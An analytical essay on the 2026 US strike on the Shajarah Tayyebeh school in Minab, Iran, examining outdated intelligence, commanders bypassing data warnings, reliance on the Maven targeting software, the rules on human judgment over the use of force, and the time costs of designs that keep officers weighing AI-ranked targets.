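On the first day of the war, an American strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, a city in southern Iran, during lessons. Drop Site News counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

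The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base. Satellite images examined by The New York Times show that a fence separated the school from the base by 2016. The Washington Post (2026) reports that the school got separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and found an outdoor play area on Google Earth from 2017.

President Trump at first blamed Iran. In March, people briefed on the military's preliminary findings told The New York Times that the United States was responsible. The Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied outdated data that labelled the school a military target, and officers at Central Command had used it to set the coordinates. Investigators had considered whether AI was to blame, but officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause and suspected human error.

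Later reports added to this account. In July, Cohen's CNN report *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* said that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in target databases that intelligence was severely out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets. In September, Bloomberg reported officials' accounts of the inquiry. According to *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, in which Hindustan Times relayed Bloomberg's report, the officials said that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on AI, especially Maven, and had expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials also blamed cuts in the staff who work on protecting civilians, and said the order for an overwhelming opening attack had left less time to finalise targets.

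Drawing on the same reporting, The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* says an analyst had reportedly noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database. According to officials cited in NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'*, the school went into Maven along with other potential targets and came out as a recommended target for the first day.

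| Claim | Support as of mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|
| An American strike hit the school | Preliminary military finding, missile evidence, video and satellite images; no formal acceptance of blame |
| The target data were out of date | Preliminary military finding and several sets of unnamed officials |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old data | Unnamed sources in Cohen's report |
| Staff relied too much on Maven to catch old data | Unnamed officials, relayed from Bloomberg; Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault |
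| Maven's process recommended the school as a first-day target | Unnamed officials, relayed from Bloomberg |
| An AI decided on its own to attack the school | The reporting does not establish this |
| How many civilian deaths the staff expected, and how long anyone reviewed the target | Unknown from these accounts |

The full inquiry could settle some of these points, but the Pentagon has withheld it. Lawmakers say Central Command received an initial version in April. In July, the Associated Press (2026) reported that there was still no final accounting more than 120 days after the strike. On 16 October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect its release before the 3 November elections.

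On this evidence, the Minab strike was mainly an error of fact. If a database labels a school as a naval base, the staff will expect few or no civilian deaths there, and even a very high weight on civilian life will not lower the target's rank. In Vietnam, dead farmers were included in body counts as enemy dead, so their deaths were not weighed as civilian deaths either.

Skipping a check, however, trades lives for speed. Suppose that 100 targets carry a warning about old data, and rechecking them all would delay the attack by 48 hours. If two of them are now schools or clinics, and striking each would kill 100 civilians, skipping the recheck saves 48 hours but kills 200 people, which is about 14 minutes saved per death. A commander willing to wait 55 minutes to save a life should order the recheck. Nobody would know in advance which two targets were wrong, but the staff could estimate the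 error rate from a sample. If Cohen's sources are right, people rather than software made this trade at Central Command, and they may never have realized they were making it.

The accounts from CNN and Bloomberg also describe different failures. In one, staff expected Maven to flag old data and took the absence of an alarm as a sign of safety, which is the type of automation bias that the aircraft test could not measure. In the other, commanders received a warning and bypassed it. Both could have happened, to different people using different databases. Better alerts would help with the first failure but do little about the second. After the strike, Palantir built tools that address the first failure by re-reviewing the intelligence behind targets and flagging inconsistencies.

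### "Humans make decisions"

Hegseth told a Senate committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions," and said AI was not making lethal decisions. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, told NDTV that he believed a human had decided on the Minab strike with help from AI. Nothing in the public record contradicts either statement.

But their statements are about who gave the approval. An officer who approved a first-day strike on a building labelled as a naval base made a decision, but he can't have weighed children's lives against the military gain if he didn't know children were there. Witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September, saying that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI has shaped (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

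A record of what people changed would be better evidence for the Pentagon's claim. If officers reviewed a thousand recommended targets and rejected 150, moved 200 down the list and chose smaller weapons for another 100, they were probably weighing the recommendations. If they approved 998, either the software was extremely good or the review was a formality, and investigators would have to read the files to tell which.

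### What the rules require

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in its current form in 2023. It requires weapon systems with some autonomy to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Lyngaas reported in May 2026 that the directive was still in effect and that it leaves open what counts as appropriate. The requirement is about the design of weapons, and software that helps a person by ranking targets or plans is not a weapon, though it may influence that person's judgment more than a missile does.

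The law of war holds commanders responsible for limiting civilian casualties whatever technology they use, but Lyngaas notes that it sets no explicit limits on where AI may be used in the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told him that the question for the Minab inquiry was whether it had been reasonable to rely on the intelligence and any AI output. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. In a non-binding report in September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab and in a second strike on the town of Lamerd.

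British policy assigns the question of whether to strike to the policy adviser, which is more specific than calling for "appropriate" judgment. The ministry's 2018 concept note imposes no duty on anyone.

Nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI by October 2024. Kahn and colleagues quote its call for training that helps people understand what AI systems can and can't do and reduces automation bias. Such training may well help people resist a bad recommendation, if the West Point results carry over to officers in the field. But it doesn't give them more time, and it can't reveal a plan that the software left out.

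### Designs that keep people weighing, and what they cost

War on the Rocks argues that armies can't keep their present form of human oversight at this pace, and should redesign it instead of abandoning it. This table lists several changes that could help, with invented times to show roughly how much time each would take at a headquarters that makes a thousand decisions in a day.

| Change | Extra time | Total for 1,000 decisions |
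|---|---|---|
| Show the best option under three different sets of weights | 3 minutes each | 50 hours |
| Record what the choice gives up, and why | 2 minutes each | 33 hours |
| Have the officer choose before seeing the AI's ranking | 5 minutes each | 83 hours |
| Hold 1 decision in 20 for a longer review | 30 minutes for each of 50 | 25 hours |

Together they come to about 192 hours of work, which 24 officers could do in eight-hour shifts. According to Kahn and colleagues, one American corps used Maven with about twenty people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand during the invasion of Iraq. An army that saves so many people can return a few dozen of them to do the weighing. But more staff can't shorten an individual decision, which would still take ten minutes longer, or forty if it was held. The delay hardly matters when a staff compares whole plans over several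 hours, but it rules out most of these changes for a ship under missile attack, where the argument from competition is strongest.

**Showing several options under different weights**, as in a sensitivity analysis, is the most direct way to keep plans from disappearing. In the invented example, it would bring plan C back. Someone still has to choose the three sets of weights, and the commander's legal and policy advisers would be better placed to do so than the supplier.

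**Recording the trade-off** could take a single line, such as "Plan B: 24 hours slower than A, 18 fewer deaths, accepted because no ceasefire is near." The record is most useful when the decision is reviewed later. War on the Rocks points out that after the mistaken drone strike in Kabul in 2021, reviewers could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed, which would be impossible if an AI nominated targets in a way no one could trace. The risk is that officers start pasting in the same sentence every time. A commander could check for this by comparing a week's entries, since identical reasons for very different strikes would suggest that officers weren't weighing the trade-offs.

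**Choosing before seeing the ranking** follows the same order as the aircraft experiment. If the officer and the software disagree, the officer has to explain the difference, at least to himself. This change takes the most work of any in the table because people do the comparison themselves, and that work would be wasted on decisions where one plan is better on every criterion.

**Slowing selected decisions** adds little delay overall, but how much it helps depends on which decisions are held. A rule that held only strikes with high expected civilian deaths would have let the Minab strike through, because the database listed the target as a naval base. A rule that held targets with old data could have caught it. Holding a small random sample as well would help with errors that no rule anticipates. A sample of 1 in 50 would catch any particular mistake only 2 per cent of the time, but over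 a thousand decisions it would give the staff an estimate of how often the list is wrong. Commanders must also be unable to waive the hold just because they are in a hurry, or it will fail in the same way as the warnings that Cohen's sources describe.

**AI as a critic**, the most ambitious proposal from War on the Rocks, would use a second system to continuously test recommendations against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. The system would run quickly, but people would have to deal with its objections. If it objected to 300 of a thousand targets and each objection took ten minutes to review, that would add 50 hours of work. Officers who found most of the objections trivial would soon dismiss the rest. War on the Rocks concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved. The two systems would also need separate data, because a critic using the same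 database would also have wrongly identified a naval base at Minab.

War on the Rocks argues that allied governments should agree which judgments stay human before armies fully integrate AI systems. Its example is a senior enemy commander responsible for scores of deaths. A strike on him would be lawful, but he is in touch with a group secretly exploring a ceasefire, and killing him would almost certainly end talks that took months to arrange. He is about to leave for an unknown location.

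If governments reserve such decisions for people, forces must wait for someone with enough authority, and extra staff can't shorten that wait. An hour's delay may mean losing the target. A minister could shorten the wait by ruling in advance that forces must not strike anyone involved in the talks, and software could apply that limit instantly. But she would have to tell the targeting staff that the talks exist, and the talks may survive only if they stay secret.
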